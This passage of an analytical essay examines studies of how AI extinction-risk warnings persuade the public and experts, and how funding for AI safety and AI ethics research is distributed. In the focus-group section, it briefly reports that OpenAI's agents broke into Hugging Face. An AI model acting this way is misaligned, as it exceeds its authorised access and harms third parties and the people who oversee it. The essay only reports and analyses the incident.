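For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They found no evidence that extinction talk caused the investment boom. They agree that executives are prominent in AI policy, but attribute this to the wealth and power the executives already had. They add that tobacco and energy executives usually played dangers down. Their explanation of the executives' influence is fair, though extinction talk could still have added to it.

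Swoboda and colleagues have weaker evidence about companies. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the image feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies worry about immediate harms. But Google was responding to a public embarrassment, so the episode is weak evidence of which dangers its executives prefer to discuss when they have a choice. A more relevant case is a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's staff agreements stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about future dangers would have little reason to restrict its employees in this way.

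California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the claim that politicians had stopped dealing with AI's present harms. They don't show that extinction talk took no time from other work, because California's legislators had to debate and pass the bill that Newsom vetoed.

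Swoboda and colleagues also question whether attention is zero-sum. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, had held steady or grown while extinction talk increased. These trends can't settle the question, because ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, and nobody observed how much interest in AI ethics would have grown without the extinction talk. If interest in algorithmic bias would have doubled without that talk but grew by only half, the data would still show an increase.

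They accept that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, for example, would probably do little to prevent extinction, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether to fund it. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which seems right, though it could still turn out to be true.

### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines are a weak attempt to persuade. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard a much stronger one from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions.

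*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what the audience believed before and after the event. Kestin and Soares were, between them, its speaker and moderator, so they were measuring the effect of their own event, and Soares leads an organisation that exists to warn about AI existential risk. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this doesn't show a 20-point rise, because respondents chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. Of the 89, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and six moved down.

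| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The Harvard audience was unlikely to be representative, because it was made up of people who had gone out on a weekday evening to hear about a book with that title. It started at 50%, and 93% of it already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about making extinction risk a global priority. In 2023, AI researchers answered nearly the same question, but without the assumption that nobody would interfere with the companies. Their median answer was 5% and their average was 16.2%.

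The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answers after an hour-long talk about something else. Some may have felt pressure to report more worry with the speaker still in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and say that anonymous polling reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second survey, the change among the remaining 89 would overstate the talk's effect.

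Kestin and Soares put the odds at 512 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift among the people who knew a little. Nine of those 15 people moved up and none moved down. If moves up and down were equally likely, the chance of all nine going up would be one in 512. Kestin and Soares compared this chance with the alternative that best fitted their data, which is the comparison most favourable to their claim. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why everyone who moved in this small group went the same way. But pressure to please the speaker could produce that result just as well as good arguments could.

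The fall among experts is only a hint, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, because it comes from two self-described experts. The difference between newcomers and everyone else is better supported, but the two researchers waited until after the event to ask how familiar people had already been with the subject. Someone shaken by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much about it after all.

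Research on other dangers supports that pattern better. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write a story, with an AI system's help, about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Their experiment on cuts to American science funding randomly assigned 1,007 people to write such a story, read a ready-made one, or write about something unrelated. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised support for it by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading one did, but writing had almost no effect among those who knew more. A second experiment with 894 people, about a cyberattack on satellites, showed the same pattern less clearly.

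Newcomers' beliefs change most, which is unsurprising because people who have spent years on the subject have probably already considered the arguments.

### Experts and short readings

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested warnings on AI professionals. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Each read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated nine statements before and after reading it, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

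In one passage, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, summarised the case for concern. Another came from Bill Joy's warning about technology in general, and a third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article on preventing the malicious use of AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level machines. The experts became slightly more concerned, but no passage had an effect that could be distinguished from chance. They found Russell's the most convincing, although it did not clearly change their views more than the others did.

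The experiment was too small to show much more. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. The experts' answers varied so widely that two groups of that size would have to differ by roughly 0.7 points on the five-point scale before the gap could be distinguished from chance. Comparing each expert's answers before and after is more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.28 points that Hoes and Gilardi measured with thousands of people.

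Field thinks experts' scepticism may come from not knowing the AI safety literature. Only 21% of the experts said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that staying running and gathering resources would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Those who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also be reversed, since people who already worry about a danger are more likely to read about it.

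His own experiment is mild evidence against his explanation. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a clear summary by Russell should have helped. On the five-point scale, AI safety researchers rated the statement that the risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, and academics rated it at 3.27. No passage came close to closing that gap, so it presumably reflects years of study or a difference in who enters the field. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme that hosts safety researchers, funded the survey, and most of the safety researchers surveyed were its fellows.

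#### Arguments and counterarguments

For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans for their probability of disaster before and after reading an argument for AI risk. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. AI Impacts calls this a "casual little survey", and some of the changes were noise, because participants who answered with a slider found it hard to select the same number twice.

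In some of the earlier, smaller rounds, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 then lowered their estimates and only seven raised them, a small sign that brief counterarguments can outweigh a warning. The order may have mattered, because the counterarguments came last. AI Impacts suggests that a reply under each one might have reversed the result again.

The argument from expert opinion, that AI must be dangerous because so many experts think so, did worst. AI Impacts found this interesting because campaigners use that argument constantly. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, for example, was persuasive almost entirely because of who had signed it. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims acquiring powerful tools.

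Advocates who ask people whether they have been persuaded get much more encouraging results. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, showed participants about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks, and 79% reported that they were more concerned afterwards. He used different people and material, so the figure isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 20%. But people who have just read a warning know which answer the questioner hopes for, and it is harder to give that answer just to please him when he asks for a probability twice.

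### Messages meant to make people act

Many people believe in a danger without signing a petition or writing to a representative, which is what a campaign needs them to do. In Jain's June 2026 poll, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of American voters thought AI would probably cause extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found a similar gap among people who rejected the statement on extinction. Only 23.4% of the reasons they gave involved disbelief that AI would cause it, and many respondents thought other threats were more urgent.

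Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings might close this gap. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to demand AI regulation that would reduce catastrophic risks too. They tested 18 slogans, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 15 screens of four slogans each, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling on each screen. Slogans about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Slogans about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

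Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, which makes people choose between slogans. This method is good at ranking slogans, but it can't show whether any of them changed a mind. If six slogans each persuaded between 90% and 95% of readers, one would still come last. With only three slogans per theme, a single bad one can also lower the whole theme's score, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate the result in their summary, where they say that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They later report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

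Still, the extinction message did badly in most groups, which is a problem for campaigners who lead with it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to care about something with no connection to their own lives. They concede that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

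The As-If Machine experiments are relevant to the last explanation. People who wrote a story about their own lives felt closer to both dangers than people who read a ready-made one, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for action rose by 0.54 on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed their questions between the experiments, which may explain part of that difference. But making a danger feel closer evidently doesn't guarantee that people will want more done about it.

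Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction slogans to fail. But organisations that plan campaigns can benefit from finding that existing campaigns use the wrong message. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, and using public anger about these to win safety tests and audits that would also catch catastrophic dangers. Critics say talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but this plan would use those harms to draw attention to extinction, or at least to laws that might prevent it.

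#### A warning and an example

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The tests, held in the summer of 2026, gave the research firm an unplanned chance to compare warnings before and after a striking incident. On 28 and 29 July, participants heard a scripted warning that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

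After more details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in for the sessions on 13 and 20 August. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped treating catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

This fits AI Impacts' poor result for expert opinion and Balzacq's view that a warning's success depends on circumstances as well as on the speaker. But it is weak evidence. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. Its staff also changed the script in other ways between the rounds, such as admitting that AI risk sounds like science fiction and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped.

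Engagious also tested a script against regulation, which promised benefits for health, food and economic growth, but participants believed few of the promises. However, the firm was looking for a persuasive case for regulation, and industry lobbyists might have written a better script against it. In the July sessions, participants supported six specific measures, such as compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, advocates of regulation may not have to persuade anyone about extinction first.

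### After the experiment ends

All of these researchers measured the effect of a few minutes or an hour, while real campaigns last for years. We can't tell from these experiments how far the effect of repeated warnings would build up or fade. If each set of five headlines raised belief by 0.25 points and nothing faded, 16 sets would move a reader from the bottom of a five-point scale to the top, though nobody thinks persuasion works like that. If the effect vanished within a week, even a hundred sets might have no lasting effect. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience on the same evening, and Field says he didn't check whether changes of opinion lasted.

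A small effect in 2024 is also compatible with a large effect earlier. When Hoes and Gilardi recruited their first participants, ChatGPT had been out for 14 months and the statement on extinction for eight. The control group, which read no headlines during the experiment, had probably read some before it. If warnings mostly change the beliefs of people new to the subject, much of that change may have happened in 2023.

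In ordinary life people also choose what they read and hear. Only 16 of the 89 people at Harvard knew little or nothing about the subject beforehand, though they were the most likely to change their minds. A book talk will mostly reach people whose views it can't change much, whereas a news programme can reach newcomers who would never have looked for the subject.

The survey doesn't show whether the new beliefs are more accurate. If the true chance of disaster, assuming nobody restrains the companies, is 5%, Soares moved his audience further from the truth, and if it is 90%, he moved them closer. The survey results would be the same in either case, including the increase in confidence, which was greatest among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the greater confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, and they may be right, but a good speaker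 can also make an audience surer of something false.

Researchers could check part of this by also asking questions with known answers, such as which tasks current AI systems can complete. If a warning improved people's scores, it would at least have informed them about what AI can do now. A warning that made people more afraid but less accurate would look much more like threat inflation.

Experiments on the public are a poor guide to what happens inside institutions. The experts in Field's survey were the participants most like the people who decide what a laboratory studies or a foundation funds, and short readings barely changed their views. People who make these decisions hear the same arguments for years from colleagues they trust, and some chose their jobs because they already believed the arguments. Nobody can randomly assign foundations to spend a decade among worried researchers,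 so evidence about funders has to come from their grants.

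## Who pays for work on AI risk, and which risks it covers

Grant records show what a donor was willing to pay for, which is harder to fake than a survey answer. But the records are incomplete. AI companies don't publish their safety teams' budgets, foundations announce pledges paid out over several years, and a dollar may pass through two or three organisations before a researcher spends it.

### The money

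Two donors who made their fortunes in software provide much of the private money for work on existential risk. One is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives with his wife, Cari Tuna, mostly through Coefficient Giving. The other is Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype.

Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The largest share has gone to global health, including malaria programmes, so these totals greatly overstate their spending on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's 2023 forum post, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, found that about $336 million of the foundation's $2.8 billion in grants, or 12 percent, went to AI safety. If that share still held, AI safety would have received about $72 million in fiscal 2025, and if it had doubled, $144 million. The share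 has probably risen, since in February 2025 the foundation announced a single call for technical safety research with about $40 million to spend over five months.

Tallinn published his own total of $51 million for 2024. He counts only "endpoint grants", meaning money that reached the organisation that would use it. Much of his money passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, so adding the fund's grants to his for the same year would count much of the same money twice.

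The Future of Life Institute's funding is harder to assign to a single year. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute tokens that it sold for about $665 million. This money can fund the institute for many years, and adding Buterin's gift to the institute's later grants would again count the same money twice.

Joint funds are also hard to assign to one type of funder. In 2023 four AI companies set up the AI Safety Fund with Tallinn, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and two foundations, and together they promised a little over $10 million. A table could list that sum under the companies, under Tallinn, or under foundations that mostly pay for work on immediate harms, since one of the two was the Packard Foundation.

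Private grants for work on existential risk from AI probably total between $100 million and $300 million a year. This range is a rough estimate, and nobody has published an audited total.

Governments add a comparable amount. Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023 and has since given it about £66 million a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal 2024, and Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Company budgets are mostly unknown. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

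Other foundations pay for work on immediate harms. In November 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million to steer AI towards the public interest. In October 2025, ten foundations, including several from the first group, announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Some of that may be money the foundations would have spent anyway.

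| Source of money | Amount | Period | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna and Moskovitz | over $600 million | fiscal 2025 | Covers all causes |
| Tallinn | $51 million | 2024 | Overlaps with the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $34 million | 2025 | Mostly Tallinn's money |
| British institute | about £66 million | a year | Covers fraud and crime as well as catastrophe |
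| US institute | up to $10 million | fiscal 2024 | Excludes staff on loan from other bodies |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | five years from 2025 | A pledge, possibly including existing programmes |

AI-linked donors also support causes that fit neither heading. *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (Observer, 2026) describes a $60 million trial of unconditional cash payments, to which Sam Altman gave $14 million of his own money. He wanted to know what would happen to ordinary people if AI changed the economy. Altman also signed the statement on extinction. This one study of an immediate harm cost more than Coefficient Giving planned to spend through its 2025 call.

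All of these sums are tiny beside spending on AI itself. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' plans for the year. The top of the range for private existential-risk grants is less than a two-thousandth of that total. The comparison is rough, since some of the new data centres will do ordinary computing and the total leaves out researchers' pay. It also doesn't show that the grants had little influence, because persuading a few hundred researchers and officials costs far less than building a data centre.

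### How a funder can shape a field

A funder can change what a field studies without telling anyone what to conclude, usually through a call for proposals. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, which did not include biased hiring software, and asked for a first pitch of 300 words. A computer scientist who needs to pay two doctoral students will choose whichever of her ideas best fits the list, and she may think that project is excellent.

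Funding calls can also bring in people from outside research. Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* reports that the Future of Life Institute invited religious groups to apply for $30,000 to $300,000 each for projects on the race to build human-level AI. Dossier is a hostile source and describes the programme as infiltration. Even if its figures are right, they don't show whether the clergy who applied were already worried about AI.

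Fellowships help determine who enters the field. MATS, a programme in Berkeley that Coefficient Giving supports, pays newcomers for a few months while they work with an established safety researcher. The researcher usually proposes the topic, and a fellow who does well leaves with a paper, a reference and friends in the field. The organisations that hire fellows afterwards often depend on the same few donors.

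Funding also affects which methods researchers use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about why so few study AI's effects on people instead of running automated tests. The researchers named a lack of time, funding and access to participants as the biggest obstacles. A test on a language model may cost a few hundred dollars in computing, while a trial with a thousand volunteers costs far more, so harms that show up only in people get less study when budgets are small. Technical researchers also valued studies of people less, and more money would not immediately change that.

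In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal departments, some of whom worked on AI rules. The Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* page lists a November 2025 investigation with the headline claim that a linked non-profit "secured influence" in this way. Placing a fellow in an office gives a funder access, but showing influence would take further evidence, such as a clause in a bill that a fellow wrote and a senator would otherwise have left out.

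Grant renewal may matter most, because it works slowly and nobody has to intend the result. Suppose a funder supports 100 researchers, half of whom think extinction from AI is likely and half of whom doubt it. Each year it renews 90 percent of the believers' grants and 70 percent of the doubters', perhaps because the believers' proposals seem more urgent. After five years, about 30 believers (50 × 0.9⁵) and 8 doubters (50 × 0.7⁵) remain. Believers now make up 78 percent of the group, so a survey of these experts would find a strong consensus even though nobody has changed their mind.

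In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied four places where the field's members recruit one another and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these support each other. A student might find the forum, get career advice that recommends AI safety, enter a competition and then cite the community's forecasts in a first paper. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the shared assumptions with them. Bo and colleagues cite this work among criticisms that the field's ties to effective altruism have made it ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders.

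This is good evidence of how the community works, but it has no comparison group. Cancer researchers also have fellowships, prizes and donors who care about the disease, and that doesn't cast doubt on whether cancer is real. Donors also helped build the field that studies AI's immediate harms. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, for example, opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and two other funders. To show that AI safety's funders distort its findings, a critic would have to find that researchers they fund reach different conclusions from equally qualified researchers they don't.

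In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new foundation with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its staff's estimates of AI risk, in either direction. This is a counterexample to the idea that funders pay only to hear their own views repeated, but a partial one, because the fund also judged the entries.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

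Two sets of researchers may rarely work together if different groups of donors fund them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove papers that matched by accident. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

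The researchers then linked authors who had written together. Of those links, 83.1 percent joined two people from the same side, a measure called homophily. If each author had kept the same number of links but chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent. It was 73.5 percent for safety authors alone and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the sides counts against each side's own percentage but only once in the total. For every such link there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83 percent, were within a side.

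The divide is real, but the 83 percent figure makes it look wider than it is. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used terms from both fields. The three percentages are consistent only if every link counted joins authors assigned to one field or the other, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83 percent figure covers fewer than half of the authors with at least two papers.

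The links between the fields depend on a small number of people. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 89.7 percent. A funder who wanted to bring the fields together could therefore achieve a lot by supporting a few dozen people.

Roytburg and Miller did not collect data on grants, so they can't tell whether money caused the split between safety and ethics research. Academic background could also explain it, since safety researchers tend to come from computer science, ethics researchers more often come from law or the social sciences, and people mostly write papers with colleagues from their own department. The donor explanation would be easy to test, because many papers name their funders in the acknowledgements. If donors are responsible, then among researchers with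 the same training, those who share a funder should be more likely to collaborate than those who don't.

### Comparing the grants with expert rankings

To test whether donors select among threats, we need a measure of how serious each threat is. The most detailed one available comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds.

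Experts picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 percent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 percent, and disinformation by 22.1 percent. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities were each picked by 21.6 percent. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got about 12.5 percent. The percentages fit a panel of about 213 people, which would mean 57 picked weapons and cyberattacks, 50 the centralisation of power, and 46 dangerous capabilities. These counts are close enough that a different panel could easily have put the risks in a different order.

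The experts rated the severity of weapons and concentrated power almost equally, at 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, if nobody took extra precautions, at 21 percent for weapons and 18 percent for concentrated power. Funding for the two is much less equal. Government institutes and company safety frameworks devote staff and tests to weapons and cyberattacks, but none has a comparable programme on whether AI companies are becoming too powerful. The Future of Life Institute offered about $4 million for research on concentrated power in 2024, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving planned for its technical call a year later.

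This looks like selection, and company research suggests one reason for it. Companies have good commercial reasons to make their products more pleasant to use, but very few to pay for studies of their own dominance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It put 39 percent under better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use, and 24 percent under interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings. Only 1 percent involved building deliberately deceptive models for study, and none dealt with the risks of many AI systems interacting. Three papers concerned "power-seeking" by AI systems, not by companies. The study counted only technical work and notes that companies keep some research private.

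The same count is also consistent with a more favourable view of donors, that they fill gaps left by others. Delaney and colleagues wanted funders to know which work companies were likely to neglect, so that grants could pay for it. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call did include work on deceptive models. Donors who fill gaps will spend little on a serious danger that others already cover, so their grants will look badly matched to any expert ranking of risks.

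#### Why the experts are not a neutral baseline

To qualify for the panel, people needed either three substantial publications or two years in a relevant job, such as one at a safety organisation or a policy institute. Donors pay for many of these jobs and publications, so past grants partly determine who counts as an expert.

In a hypothetical field of 100 experts, 20 work on weapons. Half of those 20 name weapons among their top worries, as do a tenth of the other 80, for a total of 18 percent. A donor then pays to train 20 more weapons specialists, half of whom also name weapons. Now 28 of the 120 experts do, or 23 percent. Neither the danger nor anybody's opinion has changed, but the donor can cite the higher number as proof that the grants went to the right cause.

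Saeri and colleagues acknowledge related problems. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Of 826 people invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own specialities, where they might be especially alarmed. Unsafe overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns when everyone could choose from the full list, but twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or results.

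The comparison also depends on the definition of a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A recession could cause losses that large without killing many people. With cost-effective precautions in place, the experts gave environmental harm the same 12 percent chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks. A donor who cares mainly about extinction could accept both estimates and still reasonably spend nothing on environmental harm.

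Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which risks would be cheapest to reduce. Funders should care about what the next dollar achieves, so even a perfect ranking of dangers wouldn't be enough to decide which grants to make. The comparison does show that many experts worry about concentrated power and that little money is dedicated to it, but not how much money it should get. Competition authorities also work on the problem, and no total for AI risk includes their budgets.

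### When FTX collapsed

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 came close to the best test of what a donor's money does, which would be to remove it suddenly for a reason unrelated to AI. The fund had started that February, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud.

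Some funding fell when FTX collapsed. Organisations lost grants they had already budgeted for, and some recipients later returned money to FTX's creditors. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, announced that it would pause most new commitments to long-term causes while it reconsidered its standards. But Open Philanthropy also invited FTX grantees who had lost funding to apply for help, so many of them lost less than the full amount.

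FTX's largest AI-related payment was an investment, not a grant. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic, and his companies had put in about $500 million. Anthropic kept the money when FTX failed, because FTX's creditors could sell the shares but could not take back the investment. The creditors eventually sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion.

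Public attention to extinction risk did not fall after FTX collapsed. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, published its statement on extinction six months after the collapse. Attention could have held up even if funding matters, because the Center had already received the money, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 days after the bankruptcy, would probably have drawn attention to AI risk however much donors spent. Separately from FTX's collapse, Meta's share price fell by more than half during 2022, which shrank Moskovitz's fortune.

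A researcher could get around much of this by comparing AI safety groups that relied on FTX with similar groups that relied on other donors:

Effect = (F₂ − F₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

F is the average output of the FTX-funded groups, such as papers or staff, and C is that of the comparison groups, each measured before (1) and after (2) the collapse. If the FTX-funded groups went from 10 papers a year to 12 while the others went from 10 to 16, losing the money reduced output by four papers a year, even though output rose. ChatGPT's effect cancels out if it helped both kinds of group equally. The collapse is a promising natural experiment, and the Future Fund's published list of grants makes it feasible to study, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

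### Did one cause take money from the other?

Displacement of money is easier to define than distraction. If a donor spends $10 million more on existential risk and, as a result, $2 million less on immediate harms, the displacement rate is 20 percent. It is difficult to show that the increase caused the cut, because donors also cut programmes for other reasons.

The totals show little sign that talk of extinction has displaced funding for immediate harms. Pledges for immediate harms rose from $200 million in 2023 to $500 million in 2025, while that talk was most prominent. They would perhaps have grown faster without it. But displacement also requires donors who would otherwise have funded the other cause, and the two sets of donors barely overlap. Ford and MacArthur were never large funders of extinction research. If Moskovitz and Tallinn lost interest in AI, they would be more likely to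 fund pandemic prevention than studies of biased algorithms.

For that reason, the causes most likely to lose out are the others that effective altruists support. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, writes that GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, has directed more than $2.6 billion to them and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. At about $7,600 per life, $100 million a year for AI safety would save some 13,000 people a year if it went to those charities instead. Whether AI safety is the better use of the money depends on how dangerous AI is and on whether the research helps. This trade-off is much more direct than the one between extinction and bias, because the same people choose between funding AI safety and funding global health.

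Displacement is more plausible within a single budget, such as that of the British institute, which gave up work on bias. Companies have a stronger record of cuts. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the team that helped its designers apply ethical principles to AI products. Microsoft was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, and it didn't replace the team with extinction research. OpenAI dissolved its superintelligence team a year later. At both companies, these teams competed for staff and computing power mostly with product development.

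One cause may also crowd out the other in political coalitions, but there extinction risk is the weaker cause. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the American movement against AI. It quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who says that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and more supporters. If he is right, concern about electricity prices is more likely to crowd out concern about extinction risk than the reverse.

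### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks went further than any of these critics, arguing that donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and estimates that they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk.

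That total is plausible, since Buterin's $665 million and the $336 million that McAleese found would already reach it. But Weiss-Blatt presumably counted in another way, because she calls Moskovitz's foundation "by far" the largest donor, which doesn't fit those figures. Sacks calls all of the money "propaganda money", but the sum covers many years and includes a lot of technical research. Only the part that pays for advertising and journalism is comparable to a publicity campaign.

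Sacks's evidence that the money worked is a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The figures come from an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index republished in 2025. In the same survey, the share was 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, although nobody alleges a billion-dollar campaign in either country. The American share had risen by four points since 2022, while warnings of extinction became common. Donors may have kept it from rising further, but the poll is not evidence that they did.

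Weiss-Blatt says the network is "a top down one". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was more fragmented, and that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers that billionaires discuss. He supports the movement, but polls on which AI issues voters care about are mostly consistent with his claim about people's worries. A shared donor can explain why hundreds of groups use similar language, but it doesn't show that they coordinate, and it can't explain fears that the donor never paid anyone to spread.

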